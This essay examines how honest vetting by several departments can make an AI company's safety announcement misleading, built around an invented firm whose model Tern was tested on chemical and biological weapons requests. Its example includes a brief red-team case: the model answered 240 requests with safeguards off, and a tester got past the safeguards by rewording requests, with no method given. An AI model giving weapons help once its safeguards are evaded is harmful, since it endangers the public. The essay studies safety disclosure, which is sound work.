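# Corporate deception without an individual deceiver: collectively drafted AI safety statements

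## What is the problem of deception without a deceiver?

Companies that develop large AI models usually publish a safety statement when they release a new one, either a short announcement or a longer document (a model card or system card) that describes the model, the company's tests and their results. Journalists, customers and legislators depend on these statements because few of them could run the tests themselves. Corporate deception without an individual deceiver is the problem that arises when every employee who worked on such a statement was honest but readers still come away with a false belief. It is then unclear whether the company has deceived anyone and, if it has, who intended the deception and who should answer for it.

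The example throughout is an invented company, Larkfield. Larkfield is about to release a model called Tern, and its researchers have tested whether Tern would help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. They gave Tern the same 400 requests for such help with and without its safeguards, which are filters that block dangerous requests. Tern refused all 400 with the safeguards on and gave useful answers to 240 with them off. In one afternoon, a tester also found a way to reword requests to get past the safeguards.

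The research department drafts an announcement that contains all of this, checks it against the test logs and approves it. The legal department cuts the paragraph about the 240 answers and the rewording trick, because it would show malicious readers how to attack the model. The lawyers keep a sentence warning that the results hold only as long as the safeguards do, which they think makes the same point. The draft then goes to an editor in the communications department who has never seen the missing paragraph. She thinks the warning is a truism and cuts it for length. Larkfield publishes this: "Tern met every safety requirement that we set for release. The version we are releasing today refused all 400 requests for help with chemical and biological weapons."

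Both sentences are true, and each department approved them in good conscience. Most readers wrongly conclude that nobody can get help with such weapons from Tern.

Larkfield is fictional, but the gap in its announcement is plausible. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of this kind, criticizes some developers for publishing results only for models with safeguards already applied, which makes the models look less dangerous than they might be once someone gets around the safeguards. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, warns that a developer may want to leave a near-miss out of a summary because it did no harm, even though it exposed an important weakness. Neither observation shows how often such omissions happen, or whether anyone intended them.

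### Lying, misleading, deception and selective statements

Four words need fixing before the question about Larkfield can have an answer.

**Lying** is asserting what one believes to be false. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), James Edwin Mahon gives the traditional definition, which adds that the speaker must address another person and intend that person to believe the statement. Many philosophers now reject the added intention, because a guilty witness who denies everything despite overwhelming evidence seems to lie even if he expects nobody to believe him. If Larkfield's head of research had the logs in front of him and wrote that Tern refused every request even with its safeguards off, he would be lying on either definition. A statement can be a lie even if it turns out to be true, because what counts is the speaker's belief.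 In Mahon's example, from a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner lies when he sends his interrogators to a cemetery to look for a comrade he believes is elsewhere, even though the comrade happens to be there.

**Misleading** is conveying something false without asserting it, for instance by implication or omission. Mahon borrows an example from the linguists Linda Coleman and Paul Kay. John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary answers that Valentino has been ill with mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she went out with him the night before.

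**Deception** is causing a false belief, and on the usual definition it must be intentional. Unlike lying, it doesn't require a statement. Someone trying to catch a thief can deceive him by packing a bag as though leaving on holiday. Deception also has to succeed, whereas a lie that nobody believes is still a lie.

A **selective statement** is one whose every sentence is true but which leaves out facts that would change what readers conclude. American securities law has a near equivalent, the half-truth. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), a case about a fuel oil storage company that had not discussed an upcoming limit on sulphur, the U.S. Supreme Court distinguished half-truths, which are true as far as they go but lack a critical qualification, from pure omissions, where the speaker says nothing. The National Law Review reports the Court's illustration, in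 which a child who has eaten a whole cake makes a pure omission if he keeps quiet about it and tells a half-truth if he tells his parents that he had dessert. Larkfield's announcement is like the half-truth, since the company chose to speak about its weapons tests and readers took what it published as the whole result.

Unlike lying and deception, a selective statement is defined without reference to anyone's state of mind, so one can show that Larkfield's announcement is selective by comparing it with the test logs. The announcement is also plainly misleading. It does not look like a lie, even if one treats the company itself as the speaker, because what Larkfield asserted through its communications department was true. Marsili's *Group Assertions and Group Lies* treats official company statements this way, calling them proxy assertions, which a group makes through someone with the authority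 to speak for it. Whether Larkfield deceived its readers is harder to settle.

### Why the usual definition makes a puzzle

On the traditional definition in Mahon's entry, to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. At Larkfield, the knowledge and the intention were in different offices, so nobody intended to give the public a belief that they knew to be false. The researchers knew that people could get dangerous help from Tern, but the last draft they saw would have told readers so. The editor wanted readers to think Tern was safe, but she thought so too. The lawyers knew that a paragraph had been removed but believed that the warning sentence made up for it.

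The philosopher Thomas Carson offers a looser definition, under which deceivers need not know that the belief they cause is false, as long as they do not hold it to be true. A man who assures a traveller that a bridge is safe when he has no idea of its condition therefore counts as a deceiver. Larkfield's editor still does not, because she sincerely believed what she led readers to believe.

Suppose that Larkfield were a one-woman firm, and that its owner ran the tests, cut the paragraph, cut the warning and published the same two sentences so that people would think Tern could not help with weapons. Almost everyone would call her a deceiver. The words, the readers, the false belief and the danger are the same in both cases. The only difference is that she has all the knowledge herself, while in the original case several people each have part of it. It seems odd that a company could avoid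 the charge of deception by dividing the work among departments, but just as odd to charge it with deception when everyone in it acted honestly.

### Four histories behind one announcement

A reader who later learns about the 240 answers will probably assume that somebody at Larkfield hid them. That may be right, but the same two sentences could have come about in four ways, and the published text would not show which.

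*One person planned it.* The editor has in fact seen the full results. She cuts the warning because she wants readers to think Tern is harmless, and she knows the lawyers and researchers will not read the text again. The others are honest, and she uses their approval as cover. She is a deceiver in the ordinary sense.

*Several people planned it together.* Marsili invents a case in which a firm called Nicotella learns from an internal review that the battery of its new e-cigarette can explode. The executive board decides to hide the evidence and instructs the marketing division to make claims only about the smoke. The advertisements then state, truthfully, that the smoke is safe. Marsili concludes that Nicotella misleads its customers without lying to them. The advertisements closely resemble Larkfield's announcement, and the marketing staff may have known nothing about the battery. But the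 board had a plan, which minutes or witnesses could reveal.

*Someone knew and stayed silent.* On the morning of publication, a Larkfield researcher reads the announcement. She sees that the paragraph and the warning are both gone, and she realises what people will think. She says nothing, perhaps because the release is already late or because she assumes that checking the wording is the lawyers' job.

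*Nobody saw the whole.* In the only pure case of deception without a deceiver, no single person knows both the missing facts and the final text and also has a sense of how readers will interpret it. Larkfield's case, as first told, is of this kind.

By the time the silent researcher put the page down, she knew everything a deceiver would need to know. Her case is still easy to mistake for the pure one, because she wrote none of the misleading text, her approval was honest when she gave it, and she never planned to fool anybody. Some philosophers would count her silence as deception. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, whose 1977 article Mahon discusses at length, held that one can deceive by omission, by allowing another person to acquire or keep a false belief. One of Mahon's examples is an employee who lets someone believe a news story that the chief executive resigned for health reasons,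 knowing that the company forced him out for mismanaging funds. Not everyone accepts that such silence is deception, but an inquiry into it would at least have a person to question, which an inquiry into the pure case would not.

Telling the two apart requires asking three things about every reviewer: whether she knew the missing facts, whether she saw the final text, and whether she expected readers to draw the false conclusion from it. If the answer to all three is yes for any one reviewer, the case is not pure. Some cases fall in between, such as that of a lawyer who half suspected that the warning would be edited out and preferred not to look. The answers can also change. Suppose a journalist writes to Larkfield a week later to ask about the model without safeguards, and the employee who opens the message compares it with the announcement and leaves the announcement up. A case that began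 as pure now includes someone who knows. Carson's definition of deception also covers causing a person to persist in a false belief, so the silence after the journalist's question may need to be judged separately from the original statement.

### Three possible answers

In the pure case there are three things one could say.

One answer is that Larkfield misled its readers but deceived nobody. Carson and several other philosophers use "mislead" for such cases because they think people can mislead with or without meaning to but can deceive only intentionally. Mahon's example of an innocent mix-up is a woman who announces a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, to a man who takes her to mean C. S. Lewis. Anyone who gives this answer must tell Larkfield's readers that "deceived" is the wrong word, however angry they are.

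Another view is that the company deceived them, even though no employee did. This keeps the usual definition and attributes the intention to Larkfield itself. It works only if an organisation can have an intention that none of its members has, which is a contested claim about group agency.

One can also hold that deception needs no intention. Wehofsits (2023), in *The relationship between self‐deception and other‐deception*, notes that everyday speech sometimes uses the word for inadvertent cases, though she thinks philosophers do better to keep those cases separate. Chisholm and Feehan defended a definition without intention, and Krstić's *A Functional Analysis of Human Deception* (2024) counts behaviour as deceptive when its function is to mislead, whatever the person intended. Dropping the intention requirement does not by itself identify the deceiver, which could be the company, the editor,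 or all the reviewers together.

### What depends on the answer

The most obvious thing at stake is blame. If no deception occurred, the most that anyone at Larkfield can be guilty of is carelessness, and perhaps not even that. If the company deceived, it can deserve blame that no employee shares. If deception needs no intention, an honest editor may turn out to be a deceiver, which raises the question of how much blame an innocent deceiver deserves. In *Group Responsibility*, List (2019) explains that the members of an organisation may each act reasonably in their circumstances and together cause serious harm, so that the blame due to individuals adds up to less than the harm seems to call for. He calls this a responsibility gap, referred to here as a responsibility deficit. List believes that some groups are responsible in their own right, but he warns that wanting someone to blame does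 not prove that the company is a fit target, because some harms, such as a freak stampede in a town centre, are nobody's fault.

The law also has to answer this question in some form. *California SB 53* (2025) forbids developers of the most heavily trained AI models to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which includes the risk that a model gives expert-level help with a chemical or biological weapon. The ban does not apply to statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, this exemption was added by an amendment that narrowed the bill. Everyone who approved Larkfield's announcement acted in good faith, so if the company's good faith is simply theirs, the only remaining dispute is whether the statement was reasonable. But if a company can have a state of mind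 of its own, its good faith can still be questioned.

Readers can ask a company to correct a mistake, but if Larkfield has deceived them, they can also ask for an explanation and a reason to trust its next announcement. Saying "none of our staff lied" would not answer them, because that was also true of the last announcement.

Other demands make sense whichever answer is right. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes that outside evaluators keep editorial control of their reports, that developers have only narrow rights to redact them, and that the evaluators explain whether any redaction affects their conclusions. SB 53 has a milder rule for the safety documents it requires companies to publish. A developer that redacts something must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as the reason for the redaction allows. Under such a rule, Larkfield's lawyers would have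 had to leave a note in place of the paragraph, and the editor would have seen it before she cut the warning.

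## How can honest checks add up to a misleading statement?

Two cuts, one by the lawyers and one by the editor, removed the bad news from Larkfield's announcement, although neither set out to remove bad news. In vetting, several departments review a draft and each can cut or reword whatever fails its own test, so only material that passes every test reaches the public. Each test may be sensible, but worrying facts are more likely to fail it than reassuring ones.

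A research department has good reason to publish only results it has replicated, because one-off results often turn out to be mistakes. But reassuring results tend to come from standard tests that a team runs on every version of a model, while worrying results are often surprises. The tester who got past Tern's safeguards did it in one afternoon, and a stricter research department would have cut the finding because nobody had repeated it. Researchers may also look harder for errors in results they dislike. Lambert (2006), in a law review article on overvalued shares, describes the tendency, well known to psychologists, to see what one wants to see.

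The legal department's rule is to cut whatever reads as an admission, which removes almost nothing except bad news. American securities law gives lawyers another reason to cut, because it treats a pure omission more leniently than a half-truth. According to Langevoort's *Disasters and Disclosures* (2019), courts generally find fraud in silence about a risk only once a company has said enough to put that kind of risk "in play". A cautious lawyer may therefore prefer a text that never mentions the risk. But this protects the company only if the boast is cut too, and Larkfield's lawyers took out the 240 dangerous answers while leaving in the 400 refusals.

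The communications department cuts what lay readers would not follow. Lay readers can easily understand that a model refused 400 out of 400 requests. To understand the 240 answers, they have to know what safeguards are, why the company switched them off, and why it matters how a model behaves in a form the public cannot use. Bad results usually need this kind of explanation, and an editor with 200 words has little room for it.

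### Ten results, three filters

Suppose Larkfield runs ten safety tests on its next model, and six results are reassuring and four are worrying. A reader starts at even odds that the model is safe or unsafe. Each test has a 0.9 probability of a reassuring result if the model is safe, and 0.6 if it is unsafe. The tests are independent, and the reader assumes that Larkfield has published every result.

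Bayes' rule gives the reader's new odds. She multiplies her old odds by how much likelier each result is from a safe model than from an unsafe one. For a reassuring result this factor is 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5, and for a worrying result it is 0.1 ÷ 0.4 = 0.25. On all ten results, her odds that the model is safe are

1.5⁶ × 0.25⁴ ≈ 11.39 × 0.0039 ≈ 0.044.

She converts the odds to a probability by dividing them by one plus the odds: 0.044 ÷ 1.044 ≈ 4%. A reader with the full record would be nearly certain that the model is unsafe.

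Three departments then vet the draft. The research department cannot replicate one reassuring result and one worrying result, so it cuts both. The legal department cuts two worrying results that sound like admissions. The communications department cuts one result of each kind because they are too hard to explain. Larkfield publishes the four reassuring results that remain.

| Who makes cuts | Reassuring results left | Worrying results left | Odds that the model is safe | Probability that it is safe |
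|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 6 | 4 | 1.5⁶ × 0.25⁴ ≈ 0.044 | 4% |
| Research only | 5 | 3 | 1.5⁵ × 0.25³ ≈ 0.119 | 11% |
| Legal only | 6 | 2 | 1.5⁶ × 0.25² ≈ 0.712 | 42% |
| Communications only | 5 | 3 | 1.5⁵ × 0.25³ ≈ 0.119 | 11% |
| All three | 4 | 0 | 1.5⁴ ≈ 5.06 | 84% |

Together, the departments' cuts raised the reader's probability that the model was safe from 4% to 84%, but no single department's cuts would have persuaded her that it was probably safe. If an inquiry questioned the departments separately, each could truthfully show this about its own cuts.

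The research and communications departments each cut one worrying result and one reassuring result. These cuts look even-handed but make safety seem more likely, because a worrying result carries much more weight in this example. Cutting one multiplies the odds of safety by four, while cutting a reassuring result only divides them by 1.5. To leave the reader's opinion unchanged, a department would have to cut between three and four reassuring results for every worrying one.

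If we blame the department that took the reader past even odds, the answer depends on the order in which the departments made their cuts. In the order given here, the probability rises from 4% to 11% after research, 65% after legal and 84% after communications, so the blame falls on the lawyers, who made the most one-sided cuts. If the lawyers had gone first, they would have left her at 42%, and whichever department came next would have taken her past 50%.

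Which results Larkfield cut matters more than how many. If it had chosen the six results to drop at random, there would have been 210 equally likely sets of four remaining results, and only 15 of them, about 7%, would have contained no worrying result. Random cuts would also have left readers with less evidence, but the selection would seldom have been so one-sided.

The figures are invented, and real tests would be messier. For instance, four worrying results caused by one flaw in the model should count for less than four independent ones. The figures show only that cuts like these can reverse a reader's conclusion without anyone intending it.

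### What if readers know about the filters?

If Larkfield told readers exactly what each department had removed, they could put the results back and return to 4%. Readers will usually know less than that. Suppose the reader knows that Larkfield ran ten tests, that its vetting never lets a worrying result through, and that about two in three reassuring results survive. Each test then has a 0.9 × ⅔ = 0.6 probability of producing a published result if the model is safe, and a 0.6 × ⅔ = 0.4 probability if it is unsafe. She sees four published results and knows that six are missing. Her odds are

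(0.6 ÷ 0.4)⁴ × (0.4 ÷ 0.6)⁶ = 1.5⁻² ≈ 0.44,

which is a probability of about 31%. She now thinks the model is probably unsafe, even though everything she has read about it is reassuring. A safe model would on average have given her six published results, and she got four.

A more cynical reader might believe that Larkfield always runs ten tests and publishes four reassuring results whenever it gets at least four. An unsafe model would produce at least four about 95% of the time, so the announcement gives this reader almost no evidence and leaves her about 51% confident that the model is safe.

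Knowing how many tests a company ran therefore helps readers a great deal. Disclosing the number would also help companies with nothing to hide. A company that ran only four tests and got four reassuring results would publish the same announcement as Larkfield, and a suspicious reader would discount both. The honest company can set itself apart by stating how many tests it ran and what it left out, though readers would have to trust that statement too.

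### Why later reviewers do not notice the cuts

When the draft about the ten tests reaches the editor, it contains five reassuring results and one worrying one, and she has no way of knowing that others were cut. The worrying result looks like an oddity, and dropping an oddity that readers would probably misunderstand seems like good editing. If she had seen all four worrying results, she would have had much more reason to hesitate before cutting one, so the earlier cuts changed what it was reasonable for her to do.

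Approvals make this problem worse. The research department signs off a draft to confirm that its sentences match the test logs, but the editor may take the signature to mean that the researchers think the draft is a fair summary, which nobody checked. Each signature makes the text look more trustworthy to the next reviewer. If staff base next year's announcement on this year's, they will also inherit a layout with no place for the results this one left out.

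The sociologist Diane Vaughan found something similar at NASA and called it structural secrecy. She was studying the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven crew members. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the shuttle's booster rockets, had advised against launching below 53°F. Their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, and the temperature at liftoff was 36°F.

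After working through a record of more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents, Vaughan concluded that the Challenger disaster was "mistake, not misconduct". In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) recalls that she took up the case because she wanted an example of organisational misconduct. She at first agreed with a presidential commission that NASA managers had broken rules to keep to schedule and had hidden the engineers' objections from their superiors. In the thirteenth month of her research, she examined the three most controversial apparent violations and found that NASA's staff had followed the rules in each case.

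Part of Vaughan's explanation is what she calls the normalization of deviance, in which people who see an anomaly again and again gradually come to treat it as normal. NASA had been finding O-ring damage on shuttle flights for years. The other part is structural secrecy, which *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), a volume of NASA history, describes as a lack of communication within the layers of NASA's administration. Vaughan's book on the disaster, *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), traces how knowledge ended up scattered among separate parts of the organisation. The organisation is divided in such a way that people don't learn what their colleagues know, even if nobody is keeping a secret.

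Both ideas fit Larkfield. The editor there cut the warning about safeguards because she thought it was a truism, and a company that has watched people get around the safeguards on every model it has released may well stop seeing this as news. Vaughan, however, was explaining a decision to launch, so applying her idea to public statements extends it. The Challenger managers also heard the engineers' warning, so the final decision is not a case in which nobody knew. The website Psych Safety, which covers research on speaking up at work, cites this as a reason to doubt that courage alone would have prevented the disaster, since the engineers did speak up and the relevant information still "never assembled in one place". Courage would have helped even less at Larkfield, where the editor did not know there was anything to speak up about.

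Anyone judging a company from outside could make Vaughan's mistake too. She and the commission both saw rule-breaking where employees had followed procedure. An outsider could also make the opposite error and take compliance as a sign of innocence, when an employee may have followed a procedure because she knew what it would hide.

### Companies that mislead without a plan

In *Organized illusions*, the American law professor Langevoort (1997) asks why companies hide bad news from investors when they are not selling any shares themselves. The companies seem to gain nothing directly from it. The truth usually comes out later anyway, and by then the managers may face lawsuits and a ruined reputation.

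Some of his answers assume that managers know what they are doing. Managers whose company is about to fail may decide that they have little to lose by lying. A company also cannot warn its investors in a press release without its customers and employees reading the warning, so it may mislead investors to keep customers. AI companies have a similar difficulty, and would-be attackers also read their statements.

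His other answers don't require anyone at the top to lie. Bad news has to pass up through an organisation, and in Lambert's summary, each person who passes it on is tempted to adjust it in his own favour. Employees report successes promptly but soften their problems, or keep quiet about them in the hope that things will improve. Some companies make this easier by asking staff to report only what is unusual, which leaves each employee to decide what counts as unusual. The executives may then sign public statements that they sincerely believe but that are wrong.

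Executives may also fail to recognise bad news when it does reach them. Langevoort attributes this to "perceptual filters", shared beliefs that help a company run smoothly but keep its managers from seeing certain risks. People tend to read new information as confirming what they already think, and to overrate how much they control. Companies like to hire optimists, and competition for promotion favours them further, so optimism may be strongest among the people with the most say over public statements. In Lambert's summary, Langevoort argues that the market may be very slow to punish companies that fool themselves, and that an optimistic company may even compete better than a realistic one.

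Langevoort's evidence is indirect. One of his examples is Intel, which lost a strong position in computer memory chips over about twenty years and was slow to notice. He suspects that whatever distorted Intel's business judgment could also have distorted what it told investors. He does not measure how often companies mislead people in this way.

His theory adds a stage before vetting begins. The ten results that Larkfield's departments reviewed may have been selected from a larger set. If a tester had withheld an eleventh result that was also worrying, the true probability that the model was safe would have been about 1%, and even a reviewer who compared the draft with all ten results would have missed it. The theory also makes the pure case harder to recognise, since a manager who misreads the evidence because of a shared belief is innocent, unlike a tester who withholds a bad result.

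### What is known about vetting inside AI companies

Reuters' *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists' Research on 'Sensitive Topics'* (December 2020) described a review process with several of these filters. Google had begun asking its researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before they worked on topics such as face analysis, bias in Google's own services, or the sorting of people by race, gender or political affiliation. This was in addition to an existing review for problems such as the disclosure of trade secrets. In at least three cases, Google asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light.

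Reuters compared some drafts with what Google published. One paper concerned recommendation systems, the software that chooses what to show people on services like YouTube. The draft raised concerns that these systems can promote disinformation and unfair results, provide too little diversity of content and lead to political polarization. According to the published paper, the systems can promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content". The authors also removed every reference to Google products. Both versions could be true, since the same software can do good or harm depending on how a company designs it, but they would leave readers with nearly opposite impressions.

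A cut to another paper worked like the legal filter. Researchers had found that AI systems can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training material, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. According to a person familiar with the matter, the draft explained how this might infringe copyright or break European privacy law. After Google's reviews, the researchers removed the discussion of these legal risks, and Google published the finding.

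In a third paper, on using AI to understand a foreign language, the authors softened a reference to mistakes by Google Translate at reviewers' request, a source told Reuters. They still disclosed that they had used Google Translate and, in a separate sentence, that they had reviewed and fixed inaccurate translations. Readers can conclude that Google Translate made mistakes, but only by putting the two sentences together.

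Google's review was not a pure case of deception without a deceiver. A senior manager told the recommendation paper's authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that this did not mean hiding from the real challenges. The researchers on all three papers presumably knew what had changed. Margaret Mitchell, a senior scientist at Google, warned that blocking research on grounds unrelated to scientific quality would be censorship. Google declined to comment on the story, but Jeff Dean, one of its senior vice presidents, had defended the company that month in a related dispute over a paper on the harms of AI that mimics speech. He objected that the paper dwelled on potential harms without discussing efforts to address them. It is fair to ask authors to discuss such efforts, but this skews the published record unless reviewers also ask authors who describe benefits to discuss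 the harms.

All of this evidence is several years old and concerns scientific papers rather than safety announcements. More recent evidence mainly concerns what companies publish. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) examined how developers reported tests for dangerous capabilities in models from 2024 and early 2025, and found that most companies reported tests only with safeguards or only without them. OpenAI reported both for its model o1. Google reported only tests with safeguards for Gemini 1.5, while Anthropic reported only tests of versions of Claude that rarely refused. Meta wrote little more than a sentence saying it had not found that Llama 3.1 meaningfully helped malicious users, and DeepSeek reported no safety tests for R1.

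To show what the missing half can hide, they ran two tests of their own on four models, measuring how much each knew about potentially dangerous chemistry and how often it complied with realistic dangerous requests.

| Model | Accuracy on chemistry questions | Dangerous requests it complied with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | below 15% |
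| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | below 15% |

A reader who saw only the first column would think GPT-4o and o1 equally dangerous, and one who saw only the second would think o1 no riskier than Gemini 1.5 Pro, although o1 had far more knowledge and so depended much more on its safeguards. The experiment was rough because Bowen and colleagues had no access to the models without safeguards and instead used questions harmless enough not to trigger refusals.

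These findings only partly support the filter model. Google's reporting fits it, because tests with safeguards on usually look better, and so does STREAM's criticism of developers who publish only such tests. Anthropic's reporting doesn't fit, because it included the half that would normally alarm readers and left out the half that might have reassured them. Some gaps in safety reports may therefore come from habit, or from tests that nobody ran, rather than from bad news failing more checks.

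A more recent survey, the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, used a panel of seven experts to grade nine AI companies on evidence gathered up to June 2026. For information sharing, Anthropic received a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B-, Meta a D+, and the other five a D or D-. The grades are averages of expert judgments. The index concludes that reassuring public messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverge from how their companies behave commercially and what they say about legislation. The index is evidence of a gap between words and conduct, but such a gap can come from a single executive's speech just as easily as from a draft that passed through four departments.

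The public almost never sees the vetting itself. Published reports don't list the results that reviewers removed, so an outsider who notices a missing test cannot tell whether a lawyer cut it, an editor cut it or the company never ran it. Reuters could compare Google's drafts with the published papers only because people gave its reporters access to drafts and internal correspondence. Five of nine companies answered the Future of Life Institute's questionnaire on whistleblowing, outside testing, internal use of models and safety practices, but no part of it is devoted to how companies edit their safety statements. Current and former employees could supply some of the missing information if their companies let them, but the institute's reviewers criticised Meta for actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

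## Can a company hold an intention that no member holds?

Larkfield may have meant to mislead the public even if nobody at Larkfield did, provided that a company can have intentions of its own. People talk as if it can when they say that a firm wants to enter a market or hopes to avoid a lawsuit. Sceptics reply that this is shorthand for what the directors or the staff want. The best-known argument that it can be more than shorthand comes from the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, who developed it in several papers and their book *Group Agency* (2011).

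### What makes something an agent?

List and Pettit set out what any agent must be like, then ask whether groups qualify. *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) calls their conception functional, meaning that it concerns what a thing does rather than what it is made of. For List, an agent has beliefs about how things are and goals for how it would like them to be, and it pursues these goals in line with its beliefs, responding to information from its surroundings.

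These conditions are easy to meet. List points out that even a thermostat can meet them, since it registers the temperature of a room, has a target temperature and switches the heating on or off to reach it. The conditions do not require consciousness, which List denies that companies have. Larkfield meets them easily. It treats its sales forecasts as settled, tries to reach its revenue targets and changes its prices when the forecasts change.

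List also argues that we should take this literally. Economists explain what firms do by treating them as agents that pursue profit based on their beliefs about the market. If scientists cannot explain how something behaves without ascribing a property to it, we have a good though not conclusive reason to think it really has that property. We believe in physical forces for the same reason. The argument is weakest in its assumption that there is no other explanation, since the beliefs and goals of the staff might explain a firm's behaviour just as well. List and Pettit's answer to this objection depends on a puzzle about voting.

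### How a group can disagree with all its members

*Aggregating sets of judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) describes three employees who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that the sacrifice is worth making only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and they can all bear the loss. The first employee doubts that the guard would work, the second doubts that the danger is serious, and the third doubts that they can bear the loss, so all three vote against the sacrifice. But if they vote on the three considerations separately, each passes by two votes to one, and together these results imply that they should make the sacrifice.

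The majority's views contradict each other even though each employee's views are consistent. Legal scholars first noticed this problem in courts with several judges, and List and Pettit call the general version the discursive dilemma. A group that follows its majority on every question risks contradicting itself, so to stay consistent it must sometimes overrule the majority.

A group can stay consistent by using the premise-based procedure, in which members vote only on the premises and the group accepts whatever follows. The employees would then buy a guard that none of them wants to pay for. They could instead vote only on the conclusion and keep their pay rise. But as Moen (2019) explains in *Redundant Group Agency*, that vote does not settle which premise the group should reject, so the group has made a decision without settling its reasons.

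### Why a better voting rule does not help

List and Pettit generalized the dilemma by proving that no voting rule that meets three conditions can guarantee that the group answers every question, avoids contradicting itself and accepts whatever follows from what it already accepts. The rule must work whatever the members think, as long as each member's own views are consistent and complete. It must treat all members alike, so that only the number of people who accept a proposition matters. It must also treat all propositions alike, so that if the same people accept two propositions, the group accepts both or neither.

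To prove this for three members, suppose one accepts both P and Q, another accepts only P, and the third accepts only Q. Then P, Q, and "not both P and Q" each have two supporters. The rule depends only on the number of supporters, so the group must accept all three propositions or none of them. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, it has rejected "not both", so it must accept "both" to have an answer. But "both" implies P, which it has also rejected. The same reasoning covers any larger odd number of members, and with an even number, a tie between "both" and "not both" makes the rule fail.

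So a group that wants to be consistent in every case has to give something up. It can appoint someone to decide, which gives that person more weight than the others. List and Pettit think many corporate bodies implicitly do this through their directors. The group can also encourage its members to converge until the problem no longer arises. It can decide some propositions first and derive the rest, as the premise-based procedure does. Or it can accept only what nearly everyone accepts and leave other questions open.

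The theorem shows that a consistent group cannot always match its members' views one question at a time, though it does not prove that companies have minds. In *Group agency and supervenience*, List and Pettit conclude that a group's attitudes depend on its members' attitudes taken as a whole ("set-wise"), not proposition by proposition. To find out whether the employees' company favours the guard, we have to know what its members think about the danger, the guard and the cost, because asking them about the sacrifice itself would give the wrong answer. They add that this makes group agency "nothing mysterious", since a company consists only of its people and the way they are organised.

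### Three questions for Larkfield

Suppose that before the Tern announcement goes out, Larkfield's chief executive asks the heads of the three departments whether they accept these statements:

(a) The purpose of the announcement is to reassure readers.

(b) The results we left out would undo the reassurance.

(c) Readers will take the announcement to cover everything important.

The head of legal rejects only (a), because she thinks the announcement is meant to record that Tern met the company's requirements. She accepts (b) because she has read the paragraph about the 240 dangerous answers, and (c) because people who sue companies read company statements that way. The head of communications rejects only (b), because she never saw the paragraph and has heard only that the lawyers took out some technical detail. The head of research rejects only (c), because he assumes everyone knows that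 a two-sentence announcement is a summary.

Suppose all three heads agree that the conclusion "We reassure readers by leaving out what would undo the reassurance" is true exactly when (a), (b) and (c) are all true.

| | (a) Purpose is to reassure | (b) Omitted results would undo it | (c) Readers think it complete | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Legal | No | Yes | Yes | No |
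| Communications | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes (2–1) | Yes (2–1) | Yes (2–1) | No (0–3) |
| Larkfield, by the premise-based procedure | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If Larkfield's rules bind it to whatever follows from the majority's answers, the company now holds a view about its own announcement that all three heads reject, even though each of them answered honestly.

The head of legal comes closest to being a deceiver. Anyone who accepts both (b) and (c) can almost work out that readers will form a false belief. She doesn't conclude this because she thinks the warning about safeguards is still in the text. If she had read the final version, she would have had strong reason to expect readers to be wrong about Tern, and the case would not be pure, whatever she thought the announcement was for.

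### Is the omission a means or a side effect?

The conclusion in the table can mean two things. One is that the announcement reassures readers only because the results are missing, which is a judgment about the text's effect. The other is that Larkfield left the results out in order to reassure readers, which is an intention. The three premises support only the first reading, because none of them concerns why the results are missing. Larkfield could have foreseen the effect without intending it, just as a dentist knows that drilling will hurt but does not drill in order to hurt.

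The premises do come close to an intention, because (a) is about a goal. They describe a company that wants to reassure people, believes it can do so only by leaving something out, and leaves it out. We would be suspicious of a person like that. But a person can want something, see that an act will bring it about, and do the act for a different reason. A manager who would be glad to be rid of a rival may still transfer him only because the other office needs him.

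We can settle which it is by asking what the company would do if the facts were different. Suppose readers would have stayed just as calm after seeing the results, perhaps because an outside laboratory they trusted had vouched for the safeguards. A company that left the results out only to reassure readers would then include them. Larkfield's lawyers would still cut the paragraph, because it would still help attackers.

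We can also change the other reason. Suppose Larkfield had fixed the weakness the tester found, and the paragraph gave nothing away that an attacker could use. A company that was worried only about attackers would publish it, even though readers would be alarmed. Asking both questions separates four cases:

| Would it publish the results if readers would stay reassured? | Would it publish them if they were useless to attackers? | Why the results are missing |
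|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | To reassure readers |
| No | Yes | To keep them from attackers, with the false belief as a side effect |
| Yes | Yes | For both reasons together, neither being enough alone |
| No | No | Either reason is enough alone, or there is another, such as length |

The answers can differ between cuts. The editor dropped the warning to save space, and she would have kept it in a longer announcement even if it had worried people.

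Larkfield also has to be judged by what its vetting would produce, not only by what the department heads say about themselves. Its lawyers' rule against admissions would remove the paragraph about the 240 answers in both imagined situations, whether or not the answers helped attackers, so Larkfield belongs in the bottom row. Because the rule cuts bad news year after year, an outsider could easily mistake it for a plan to keep the public calm.

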